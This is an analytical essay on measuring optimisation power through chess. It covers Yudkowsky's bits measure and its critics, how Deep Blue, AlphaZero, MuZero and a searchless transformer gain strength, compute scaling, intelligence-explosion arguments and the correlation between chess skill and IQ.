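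Deep Blue fails the cross-domain part. Yudkowsky compared it to a bee building hives and a beaver building dams, neither of which builds what the other does. A human can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) treats Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI because it couldn't apply its abilities to unrelated problems.

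He also imagined Kasparov free to beat Deep Blue by any means, such as kicking the computer off the table. The kick takes very little optimisation compared with Deep Blue's search, but it works through a chain of causes that the machine couldn't model or resist. If that is right, many bits of optimisation inside the game can be worth less than one or two outside it.

Yudkowsky defined efficiency as optimisation power divided by the resources used. He called evolution stupid by human standards even though it built the butterfly, because it needed so many organisms and so much time. Hanson thought this simple division made little sense. He wanted a production function, an economist's formula relating output to each of several inputs, which would show how much an increase in any one of them would help. Yudkowsky replied that economists can use market prices to value inputs and outputs, whereas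 a creative intelligence often succeeds by eliminating an intermediate step that everyone else was pricing. Hanson granted that a production function leaves things out but still thought it far closer to reality than dividing by "resources".

I think Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange, as chess illustrates. In three minutes, Deep Blue could examine some 800 million times as many positions as de Groot's master considered. If each wins a game worth the same number of bits, the master is more efficient per position by the same factor. Counting electricity or years of preparation would give other ratios, and the definition doesn't specify which resource to use. A commenter on the follow-up post made the related point that most people would call a supercomputer that thinks at the level of a third-grader more intelligent than a phone that thinks at the level of a second-grader on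 a thousandth of the resources.

Neither post gives a formula for the cross-domain part. Writing one would require deciding which domains count and how to weight them, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do in their formal definition of intelligence, which averages performance over many environments.

### Exhaustive search and repeated games

Tyler's best-known objection, in the comments on *Optimization*, was that the measure rewards brute force. If it excludes the number of evaluations, the time and the hardware used, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. A program that searched Shannon's entire game tree would play perfectly and get the highest possible score, although the method involves no cleverness.

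In *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong asked whether anyone had a fully defined measure, and a critic raised the same complaint in the discussion. The reply was that a system gets bits only for outcomes it achieves. An AI that faces destruction within a year and spends that year on an exhaustive search achieves nothing and scores zero. In chess, a program that tried to search the whole game tree would lose on time before making a move. The critic mostly accepted this, but noted that the same search would score differently with ten minutes than with ten years. The score therefore has to apply to a whole system, including its hardware and time limit, and not to an algorithm alone. CCRL already treats engines this way when it specifies a processor and a time control.

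A system can also score more bits just by repeating its task. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that always puts an eight-state puzzle into its best state. Solving the puzzle once is worth 3 bits and solving it twice is worth 6, yet the machine hasn't become any stronger. The obvious fix is to divide the bits by the number of attempts. Yudkowsky had made a related observation that Deep Blue's programmers optimised once, when they wrote the program, while Deep Blue had to optimise every game separately.

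Dividing solves only part of the problem, because the total still depends on what the player was aiming at. Suppose a player wins 60 out of 100 games, with no draws, against opponents the baseline player would beat half the time. If each game is a separate target, every win is worth 1 bit and the player earns 60 bits. If the target is the overall score, the same result is worth only 5.1 bits, because the baseline player would win at least 60 games about 2.8% of the time. The second figure seems closer to what people mean by a strong performance, since counting game by game would give 50 bits even to a player who won exactly half the games.

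### Wealth, solved games and difficulty

Another example in the same comments raises Hanson's question about wealth. A village idiot who is given the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about many outcomes that Einstein can't, so he has more optimisation power, but nobody would call him more intelligent. In later work on the measure, Armstrong accepted this kind of result. He argued that an idiot king does have more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, and that the aim was to measure how powerful a system actually is. That seems right for judging what a system might do to the world, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat bits as a measure of intelligence.

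Chess avoids much of the problem because both sides start with equal armies and usually get equal time. This is an advantage of games as tests, since a difference in results can't come from one side having started with more pieces. Resources can still be unequal, because ordinary chess rules don't limit how much hardware an engine's owner can buy, such as the special-purpose chips used in Deep Blue.

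Another objection concerned solved games. By 2008 a program could play provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. A commenter suggested that Yudkowsky's reasoning implied, oddly, that checkers needs no optimisation, because a solved game runs as mechanically as water flowing downhill. But the measure compares a player's results with those of a random mover, whether or not anyone understands the player's method. A random mover would still do badly against good opponents, so a perfect player's results are as improbable under that baseline as they were before anyone solved the game. One reply in the thread called the checkers program the most powerful possible optimiser for its domain, though perhaps not the most efficient.

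A subtler form of the objection came up in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. If bits measure surprise, someone who wrote the program and knows what it will do should assign it fewer bits. Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimisation, and others there defended the measure as a comparison with a world without the optimiser. Knowing how an engine works changes what we expect from the engine, but needn't change what we expect from a player that moves at random. This defence works well for chess, where everyone can agree on random play as the baseline, but less well where observers disagree about what would have happened without the optimiser.

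The bits also don't measure how hard a problem is. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones, and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the output must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although a few lines of code can solve the first task but not the second. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because a human mind finds the short program without noticeable effort. Someone who could only try outputs at random and learn whether each was right would find the first task harder than the second.

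That is a fair defence of the definition, but it limits what we can conclude from the 196 bits. They measure how small a target a chess player hits, and a small target may be easy to hit for anyone with the right method. A commenter on Armstrong's question gave a clearer example, in which a random guess has the same chance of solving a subtraction problem as a notoriously hard logic problem. A pocket calculator that solves the first would score as many bits as a revolutionary algorithm that solves the second.

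### How much better is better?

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong himself worried that the measure ignores how good an outcome is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to hit than the human one but only slightly better, and he didn't think such an AI would be one to fear. Some commenters attributed this to the problem being solved, not to a flaw in the measure. If half of all possible solutions are 99% as good as the best, finding the best one gains little, however rare it is. I find this convincing as a defence of the arithmetic, but it also means we can't tell from bits alone how much a system will accomplish.

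Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely, a draw is worth half as many points as a win but only about 37% as many bits, so ranking two players by bits can reverse their order by points. A player who draws all 100 games scores 50 points and averages 0.58 bits a game, while a player with 45 wins and 55 losses scores 45 points but averages 0.71 bits.

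A utility function might help, because it uses numbers to record how much more the optimiser values one outcome than another, which a ranking leaves out. But its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a satisfactory measure shouldn't change when someone picks different ones. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that Altair had this problem when he tried to define optimisation through the rate at which utility changes.

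One proposal in that post measures every outcome relative to the worst one. It takes the fraction of the baseline's average gain over the worst outcome that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and the score is the negative logarithm of that fraction. If a win, draw and loss in chess are equally likely under the baseline, the fraction for a win is two thirds, which gives 0.58 bits. The post claims that adding an imaginary result with a hugely negative value and no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low. By my arithmetic, it pushes the score for a win up towards 1.58 bits, the value in Yudkowsky's original measure. Either way, the score depends on an impossible event, which is a good reason to reject the proposal.

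John Wentworth showed another approach, which turns any utility function over finitely many outcomes into a probability distribution in which outcomes the optimiser values more are more probable. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the number of bits needed to describe the results with a code built for that distribution. But each extra unit of utility counts as exactly one extra bit of optimisation power, so scoring a chess win as 100 points instead of 1 would multiply the player's optimisation power by 100.

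### Scoring choices instead of outcomes

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger moved the measure from outcomes to actions. Let $p$ be a baseline distribution over actions and $U$ a utility function. The optimisation power of an action $a^*$ is

$$-\log_2 P_{a \sim p}\big(U(a) \ge U(a^*)\big),$$

the negative logarithm of the chance that a random action would be at least as good. Finding the single best of 30 legal chess moves is worth 4.9 bits on this definition, whether or not the player goes on to win.

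To score a whole system, Hubinger used a quantiliser, an imaginary agent that ranks the available actions and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The system's score in bits is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the value at which the quantiliser does as well as the system. (Hubinger asks for the smallest $q$ that does at least as well, but must mean the largest, since shrinking $q$ generally makes the quantiliser better.) For example, a chess player who does as well as a quantiliser picking from the best three of 30 legal moves has $q = 0.1$, or about 3.3 bits. A random mover scores zero, which is an improvement on Yudkowsky's version, where it averaged 1.1 bits.

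Hubinger wanted to know whether a training method serves some goals better than others, so he needed scores that are comparable between easy and hard goals. The fraction of policies that do at least as well as the system provides such a score. Calculating it requires a baseline distribution over policies, and for a general measure he suggested a universal prior, which gives more weight to simpler policies.

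That choice puts an odd limit on the optimisation power of chess players. A program that applies Shannon's max-min rule to the end of every possible game plays perfectly and is very short, perhaps a few thousand bits long. A universal prior gives this program a probability of roughly two to the power of minus its length, so no chess player can have many more bits of optimisation power than the program's length. The program's impossible running time doesn't count against it. Tyler's complaint about exhaustive search therefore applies to this baseline too, unless the prior also penalises slow programs.

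### What a better measure would have to do

A follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, three months later, set out formal requirements for a measure based on utility. The measure should change smoothly as probabilities and utilities change, and should not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale. It should be zero when average utility stays at the baseline level, and higher whenever average utility is higher. If a system performs one way half the time and another way the other half, its score should be the average of the two scores.

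The follow-up proved that any measure meeting all of these conditions is just average utility, rescaled so that the baseline is zero. In chess, the simplest such measure is the player's expected score minus the baseline player's. A player who scores 91% where the baseline player would score 50% has an optimisation power of 0.41 points a game. This number is sensible, but it adds nothing to what a tournament table already shows. The result doesn't quite rule out a cleverer choice of unit, but the follow-up treated it as moderately strong evidence that a more interesting measure must violate one of the conditions.

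Yudkowsky's measure fails several requirements. It isn't smooth, because a tiny change in value can swap two outcomes in the ranking and sharply change the number of bits. It also doesn't always give better average results a higher score, as the example of the player with 45 wins showed.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the averaging condition instead. His measure is the smallest shift in the baseline probabilities that would give an average result at least as good as the one achieved. A system that disturbs the world a great deal for a small gain gets credit only for the small shift that would have been enough. The size of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard quantity in information theory, expressible in bits.

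Under this measure, optimisation power rises nearly linearly with Elo beyond the first few hundred points, with each further 400 points adding about 1.7 bits. If the baseline player is level with the opponent and draws are left out, as before, a player 400 points stronger than the opponent has 0.8 bits, a player 800 points stronger has 2.3, and a player 1,200 points stronger has 4.0. Under Yudkowsky's measure, the same three players all have less than 1 bit.

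However, the straight line depends on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which generally has a different value when the two distributions are swapped. Garrabrant's formula for gains uses the divergence from the baseline to the improved distribution, which makes it very sensitive to how rarely a strong player loses. In the opposite direction, the score in this example could never exceed 1 bit, however strong the player became.

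## What produces game strength, and what more computing buys

A rating, or a number of bits, measures how well a player does but not where the ability came from. At least four methods have produced very strong chess players. They differ in how much of the work was specific to chess and how much would carry over to other tasks.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue ran a much faster version of Shannon's search, and a technique called alpha-beta pruning let it skip much of the tree. In Shannon's example, White's first option is worth +1. If the search then finds a Black reply to the second option that leaves White at −7, it can skip Black's other replies to that option, which is already worse than the first. Pruning therefore saves time without changing the chosen move.

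Another refinement is to keep searching captures and checks until the position is quiet, and only then evaluate it. If the search stopped halfway through an exchange of pieces, the material count would be misleading.

Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals for Deep Thought, an earlier machine, was to see what would happen if a good chess computer became a thousand times faster. Earlier results already gave some reason to expect a lot from speed. *Computer Chess and Search* describes a world championship playoff in which Belle, a fast machine, convincingly beat a more selective program, and calls the result perhaps the best evidence that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

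Deep Blue was designed to use chess knowledge as well as speed. Its team's design slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processors, describe a plan to put every evaluation term from chess books onto the chip and add terms for every known weakness of computer players. The finished machine had 480 of these chips.

Alpha-beta search works for other two-player games in which both sides can see everything. But the chips' evaluation terms and move-generating circuitry were specific to chess, so the chips would have been useless for Go.

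### AlphaZero

AlphaZero replaced the hand-built evaluation with a neural network that learned from self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the game's result, $v$.

The program uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree, preferring those that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions and that it hasn't tried often. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses the value to update the averages for the moves that led there. In training, AlphaZero did this 800 times per move. The share of visits each move received gives a new set of probabilities,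 $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the network's original set because it takes into account the evaluations of positions further down the tree.

When the game ends, its result $z$ is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third penalises large parameters. In effect, the network learns to predict without searching what the search took 800 steps to find, and the next search starts from those better predictions.

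In chess, this loop ran through 44 million games in nine hours. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the network. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours of training. The fully trained version then won a 100-game match against it, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a score of 64%.

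One commenter on Felten's post at Princeton CITP complained that the match was unfair because Stockfish had to play without its opening and endgame tables and spend exactly a minute on each move, instead of saving time for hard positions. Felten agreed that a full assessment of AlphaZero needed more experiments. The method's later record is better evidence than the match. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same design, was rated 3444 on one of CCRL's lists in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Stockfish was rated 3652 on that list, but it now also uses a neural network to evaluate positions, within its older search.

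AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues call this arguably more human-like. Examining fewer positions does not necessarily mean using less computing, because AlphaZero's network does far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish's old evaluation did.

Alpha-beta search takes maximums and minimums of its evaluations, so a single badly misjudged position can determine the chosen move. AlphaZero's search averages evaluations over many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors therefore tend to cancel out.

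AlphaZero's designers built in some knowledge of each game, including the exact rules, a grid-shaped input that matched the board, and an encoding of the possible moves. They also scaled its random exploration to the typical number of legal moves and cut off very long games. Apart from that scaling, the same settings worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

### MuZero

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out what position follows each imagined move. DeepMind removed that requirement in MuZero, presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019).

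MuZero turns an observation, such as a Go board or the screen of an Atari video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It learns to predict how that state changes after each action, and searches through the predicted states much as AlphaZero searches through real positions. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of which action to take, the eventual outcome and the next reward, so it need not correspond to a picture of the board.

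DeepMind (2020) explains that during training, MuZero's model runs alongside recorded experience. At each step it predicts the rewards that followed, the result of the earlier search and the latest reward. In Atari tests, a variant called MuZero Reanalyze spent 90% of its planning on working out what it should have done in past episodes, rather than on collecting new data.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and outperformed earlier methods on a set of 57 Atari games. Its method is the most reusable of the four because nobody has to write down the rules in a form that the search can use. But MuZero still needs a running copy of the game, outside its own model, that accepts its moves and returns the result of each move and the score.

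### A transformer that plays without search

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to play chess without looking ahead.

They took 10 million human games from Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They divided the chance of winning into 128 bins and trained the transformer to predict the right bin for each position and move. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

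The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and memory can't account for that because only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data.

Against other programs, however, the transformer's rating was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this may be because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two pools of players aren't comparable, and because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Stockfish had a rating of 2713 against programs when limited to 50 milliseconds per move, the same limit it had when labelling the training data. On those ratings, the transformer would score about 8% of the points against Stockfish.

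*Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) points out that the method used by Ruoss and colleagues relied heavily on Stockfish's search to label the positions. That search took place before training instead of during the game, so the method doesn't show that strong chess is possible without search. They accept that it requires a strong teacher and probably can't do much better than that teacher.

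The program also needed some help while playing. A mate in three and a mate in five both counted as a 100% chance of winning, so the transformer could switch between plans and sometimes failed to finish off a won game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

Self-play can also produce a strong player of this kind. In the same tests, one of Leela's networks, with its search switched off, reached a rating of 2318 against programs. If Leela followed AlphaZero's recipe, search had still shaped the network's training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, describes a transformer built for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a network could absorb a search algorithm.

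### General methods, narrow players

AlphaZero's training method is more general than the players it produces. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, states that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The chess network can't take a Go position as input or produce a Go move. Its output covers 4,672 possible chess moves, each made up of a starting square and a type of movement, while the Go network's output covers 361 points and a pass.

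| System | Specific to the game | Reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Evaluation terms, move generator, chips | Alpha-beta search |
| AlphaZero | Rules, board and move encoding, trained network | Self-play, tree search, training procedure |
| MuZero | Trained network, including its model of the game | The same, plus learning a model from experience |
| Searchless transformer | Stockfish's labels, encoding, trained network | Training a network to imitate a slower procedure |

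"AlphaZero" can mean either the program that beat Stockfish, which plays only chess, or the training procedure, which can learn at least three games. That gives the procedure a real but limited generality, and *Learning to Play* suggests that the network's structure must contain some element of general learning. A chess rating doesn't measure this generality. Stockfish 8 played no game but chess, and its rating was only about 100 points lower. The evidence for AlphaZero's generality came from running the same procedure on shogi and Go.

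All four methods require a clear way to determine who won or which position is better. Deep Blue uses this in its search and the other systems use it in training, and it ultimately comes from the rules of chess.

Game-playing programs also depend on fast trials in which mistakes do no harm. Deep Blue could try out 200 million positions a second, and AlphaZero could finish 1,400 games a second. The trials come from either a simulator or recorded play. Ruoss and colleagues used recorded human games, but they still needed Stockfish, which has the rules built in, to judge moves the humans hadn't played.

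The shop with the missing umbrellas offers none of this. An owner who raises prices and loses the regulars can't reset the shop and try again, and may need a year to find out whether the decision was a mistake. MuZero's learned model would help with the unwritten rules, but each trial could still be slow and impossible to undo.

### What ten times the computing buys

In chess, each extra turn of look-ahead multiplies the computing needed. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten moves available at each turn, where looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million. If each extra turn of depth adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing.

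Their data on chess and Go fit that pattern. They collected 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when computing power grew about a hundred million-fold, and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. They found a gain of 246 points in Go, using 104 results from 1990 onward. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure, 200 points, when planning the hardware needed to beat Kasparov.

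We can also estimate the value of search by comparing an engine with its own network. In Ruoss and colleagues' internal tournament, AlphaZero was rated 1777 when it played its network's top-ranked move without searching, and 2470 when it ran 400 simulations first. That is a gain of 693 points over about 8.6 doublings in simulations, or 80 points per doubling. Leela gained 66 points per doubling on the same comparison. These averages don't show whether the first doubling was worth more than the last.

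| Game and source | What increased | Elo per tenfold increase | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Deep Blue team | Machine speed | 200 | 60 |
| Chess, Thompson and colleagues | Computing power, 1957–2019 | 242 | 73 |
| Go, Thompson and colleagues | Computing power since 1990 | 246 | 74 |
| Chess, AlphaZero in Ruoss and colleagues' tests | Search, 1 to 400 evaluations | 266 | 80 |
| Chess, Leela in the same tests | Search, 1 to 400 evaluations | 218 | 66 |
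| Hex, Jones | Training, boards from 3×3 to 9×9 | 500 | 150 |
| Hex, Jones | Search, 9×9 board, up to 512 positions | about 425 | about 128 |

The Hex figures come from a much more controlled experiment. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another. He also compared the best ones with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

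At each board size, as training compute increased, the best available rating stayed flat at first, then climbed steadily, then levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well, and the predictions improved as Jones included more sizes.

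Jones also found that training and search can replace each other. On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. The search figures in the last row of the table follow from this ratio. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's search data and extrapolated it accurately to larger searches.

The slopes have a simple interpretation. If ten times the computing adds $s$ points, then the Elo formula gives player A an expected score of

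$$E_A = \frac{C_A^{\,s/400}}{C_A^{\,s/400} + C_B^{\,s/400}}$$

against an otherwise identical player B, where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the amounts of computing. With Jones's slope of 500, a player with twice the computing scores about 70%. With Thompson and colleagues' 242 for chess, it scores about 60%.

Jones rounds his figure to two thirds, which matches a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time, which corresponds to an Elo slope of exactly 400. Perhaps a Hex player with more computing has a larger pool of strategies. Jones says the agreement with this model may be a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, so the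 straight line on the Elo scale is not peculiar to Hex, though its slope varies between games.

Thompson and colleagues also make a stronger claim about chess, that computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance and that things like better algorithms account for the remaining 12%. The second part doesn't follow, because software and hardware both improved over those 62 years, and a regression that includes only hardware will attribute to hardware much of the improvement that came from software. They themselves note that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have reached Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power.

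If the Deep Blue team's 200 points is closer to the effect of speed alone, then the hundred million-fold increase accounts for 1,600 points. Thompson and colleagues' programs gained about 37.6 points a year, or some 2,300 in total, so roughly 700 would be left for better software. This split is rough, partly because better software can change how much an engine gains from faster hardware. In Go, computing explains only 49% of the variation, even by their method.

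An engine's strength also depends on how it spends its time. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish in two ways, each using about 1.5 seconds per position. Its rating was 2711 when they divided the time equally among all legal moves, and 2935 when they let Stockfish allocate it. The 224-point difference is nearly as large as the gain Thompson and colleagues associate with a tenfold increase in computing.

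### Chess curves in arguments about AI progress

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve the technology that produces them, and the improved systems do this even faster. Felten used the straight-line rise in chess ratings as evidence against it, because it showed that exponential inputs don't always produce exponential improvement.

Setting aside the choice of rating scale, chess is a fair example of that limited point. But it is poor evidence about an explosion, because chess programs don't help to build better computers or write better chess programs. Suppose the rating is $R = k\log_{10} C$, and computing grows by $g$ factors of ten a year. Then

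$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kg.$$

Thompson and colleagues put $k$ at 242 and $g$ at 0.14 for chess, so the rating rises 34 points a year while $g$ stays constant. If a stronger system also made computing grow faster, so that $g$ rose in proportion to $R$, the rating would grow exponentially, even on the same logarithmic curve. Whether an explosion happens depends on that feedback, which has not occurred in the history of chess.

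Yudkowsky made a related argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper on how much further a mind could improve by reinvesting its cognitive work in itself. Historical trends such as the growth of computing power came from human researchers whose brains stayed much the same, so we can't infer from those trends what would happen if the researchers ran on the computers they were improving.

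Yudkowsky also used chess to compare the returns to different kinds of thinking. In 1999 Kasparov won a game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that adding more brains is a poor substitute for having a better one, because people can share only a tiny part of what they are thinking. That is plausible, but the game is weak evidence for it. Voting is a crude way to combine opinions, and most of the voters were far weaker than Kasparov, so the result may show more about voting on chess moves than about how a research team or a group of AI systems would perform.

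Readers of Felten's post disagreed about whether any of this applies outside games. Michael Morehouse pointed out that once a near-perfect machine exists, people can make unlimited copies of it. Felten replied that more near-perfect chess players would make very little difference to human life. Morehouse agreed about chess but said people would have every reason to copy a machine that was equally good at picking stocks. Another commenter objected that success at board games doesn't transfer to stock-picking or management, where some facts are hidden and the possible actions aren't a fixed list. Felten's reply depends on chess skill having so few uses, so it doesn't apply to more useful skills.

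AlphaZero shows another weakness in forecasts based on ratings. Its 64% score against Stockfish is worth about 100 rating points, or two years of progress at the rate Felten gives. On a graph of ratings over time, it would be only slightly above the trend line. But a rating can't show that a general training procedure had replaced decades of work on chess within hours.

Thompson and colleagues found similar patterns outside games. Ten times the computing was associated with three-day temperature forecasts that were a third of a degree Fahrenheit more accurate, and with 6.7 more points out of 100 in predicting the shapes of proteins. They argue that if the price of computing stops falling, steady progress in such fields will soon cost too much. These results are better evidence of a wide pattern than chess alone, although the protein result rests on five systems. They show that several specialised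 tasks need exponentially more computing for steady gains on their usual scales. They don't give a common rate for thinking in general, because there is no shared scale for comparing a third of a degree with 242 Elo points.

If the human range, from beginner to world champion, is narrow compared with what machines can reach, an AI system might go from clearly inferior to clearly superior with little warning. AI Impacts, a project that collects historical evidence about AI, found that chess programs took roughly half a century to get from beginner level to beating every human. Thompson and colleagues' growth rate of 37.6 points a year gives the same result, with the climb from 1000 to Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 taking 50 years.

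The 50 years that chess programs took to cross the human range count against the idea that machines always cross it quickly, but that time depended on how fast computing grew. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, the climb requires nearly eight such increases, and chess programmers got one about every seven years. A field whose computing grew tenfold every year would make the same climb in about eight years. The time also depends on where the count begins. AlphaZero went from random moves to better than Stockfish in four hours, after researchers had spent decades working out how to build it.

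## Whether game skill goes with general ability in people and language models

A correlation between chess skill and other abilities would not by itself show that learning chess improves those abilities, because people who already have them may take up chess more often or learn it faster.

### Chess players on cognitive tests

Small studies of chess and intelligence have produced conflicting results. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) lists several. In 1927, Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik found that eight grandmasters had no advantage over non-players in general intelligence. Unterrainer and colleagues (2006) found almost no relation between test scores and chess ratings in a sample of 25. De Bruin and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of 0.47 among 21 young beginners, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.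 These results could still be consistent with each other, because samples this small could easily produce a correlation of either zero or 0.47 if the true one were about 0.24.

Burgoyne and colleagues got 0.24 by pooling 19 studies with 1,779 participants. They grouped the tests by type of ability, then by whether their content was numerical, verbal or visuospatial.

| Test | Correlation with chess skill | 95% interval |
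|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving new problems) | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Knowledge and comprehension | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.39 |
| Full IQ test | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.38 |
| Numerical content | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Verbal content | 0.19 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Visuospatial content | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that cognitive ability accounts for about 6% of the variation in chess skill. If both follow a bell curve, the player with the higher test score is also the stronger player in about 58% of randomly chosen pairs.

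Chess skill predicts intelligence just as weakly. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points for IQ scores and about 200 for chess ratings. With a correlation of 0.24, a player rated 200 points above another should score only 3.6 IQ points higher on average. Knowing someone's rating would reduce the standard deviation of their likely IQ scores from 15 points to 14.6.

The apparent exception, the row for full IQ tests, rests on only six correlations. One of them was −0.51, from an elite group of young players that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied. Without it, the average rises to 0.24. Dropping a result after seeing it is not very convincing, but even with it included, the interval was wide enough to contain 0.24.

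### Does the link fade among strong players?

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that acquired skill gradually replaces general ability, so intelligence matters for beginners but not for experts. Burgoyne and colleagues found some support for this. The correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 among unrated players and 0.14 among rated players. It was 0.32 in young people and 0.11 in adults. In samples with an average rating of 2000 or more, it was −0.10, with an interval that included zero.

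These comparisons overlap too much to show whether age or skill explains the difference, because every adult sample consisted of rated players. The studies measured rated players' skill by their ratings, but nearly always used a chess test for unrated players.

The rated samples also covered a narrow range of skill, with a standard deviation of 148 points instead of the usual 200, which makes correlations look weaker. Height and weight, for example, would look barely related in a group of people who were all about the same height. The standard correction for this raises 0.14 to about 0.19, which closes only a quarter of the gap. Closing the rest would require a true standard deviation of about 350 points. That is conceivable among all chess players, but too wide for tournament players according to Burgoyne and colleagues' figures.

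Selection could even produce a negative correlation between test scores and playing strength among elite players. Suppose that players can reach the top through high ability, a lot of practice, or a mix of the two. The elite players with lower test scores will then tend to be the ones who practised most, and that practice may make them stronger players. In that case, the higher scorers would look like the weaker players within the elite, even though ability had helped all of them get there.

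*Checking the "Academic Selection" argument*, by Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, found that chess players also did better than non-players on cognitive tests, by about half a standard deviation. That is 7.5 points on an IQ scale, slightly more than the 7.2 points that a 400-point rating advantage would predict. On these averages, playing chess at all is better evidence of general ability than a large rating lead over other players.

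### What chess lessons do for children

None of this shows that chess makes people cleverer. To find out, researchers have to teach chess to some people and compare them with others who didn't learn it. Most of these experiments involve schoolchildren, who should have the most to gain because their abilities are still developing.

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. Learning to drive one car helps with driving another, which is near transfer. If learning Latin made people better at mathematics, that would be far transfer.

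Supporters of far transfer from chess argue that the game exercises memory, reasoning and concentration, which then improve for every other purpose. The argument against it goes back to Thorndike and Woodworth, who proposed that skills transfer between two tasks only to the extent that the tasks share elements. Research on experts fits their view. Strong players recognise tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces, which are useless for anything except chess. Even within chess, players' expertise carries over only partly from the openings they specialise in to other openings.

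Early results from schools suggested that learning chess improves academic and cognitive skills. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, pooled 24 studies with 2,788 pupils who learned chess and 2,433 who did not. The chess groups did better by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. An advantage of 0.34 would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. Longer courses had larger effects, as one would expect if the lessons were responsible.

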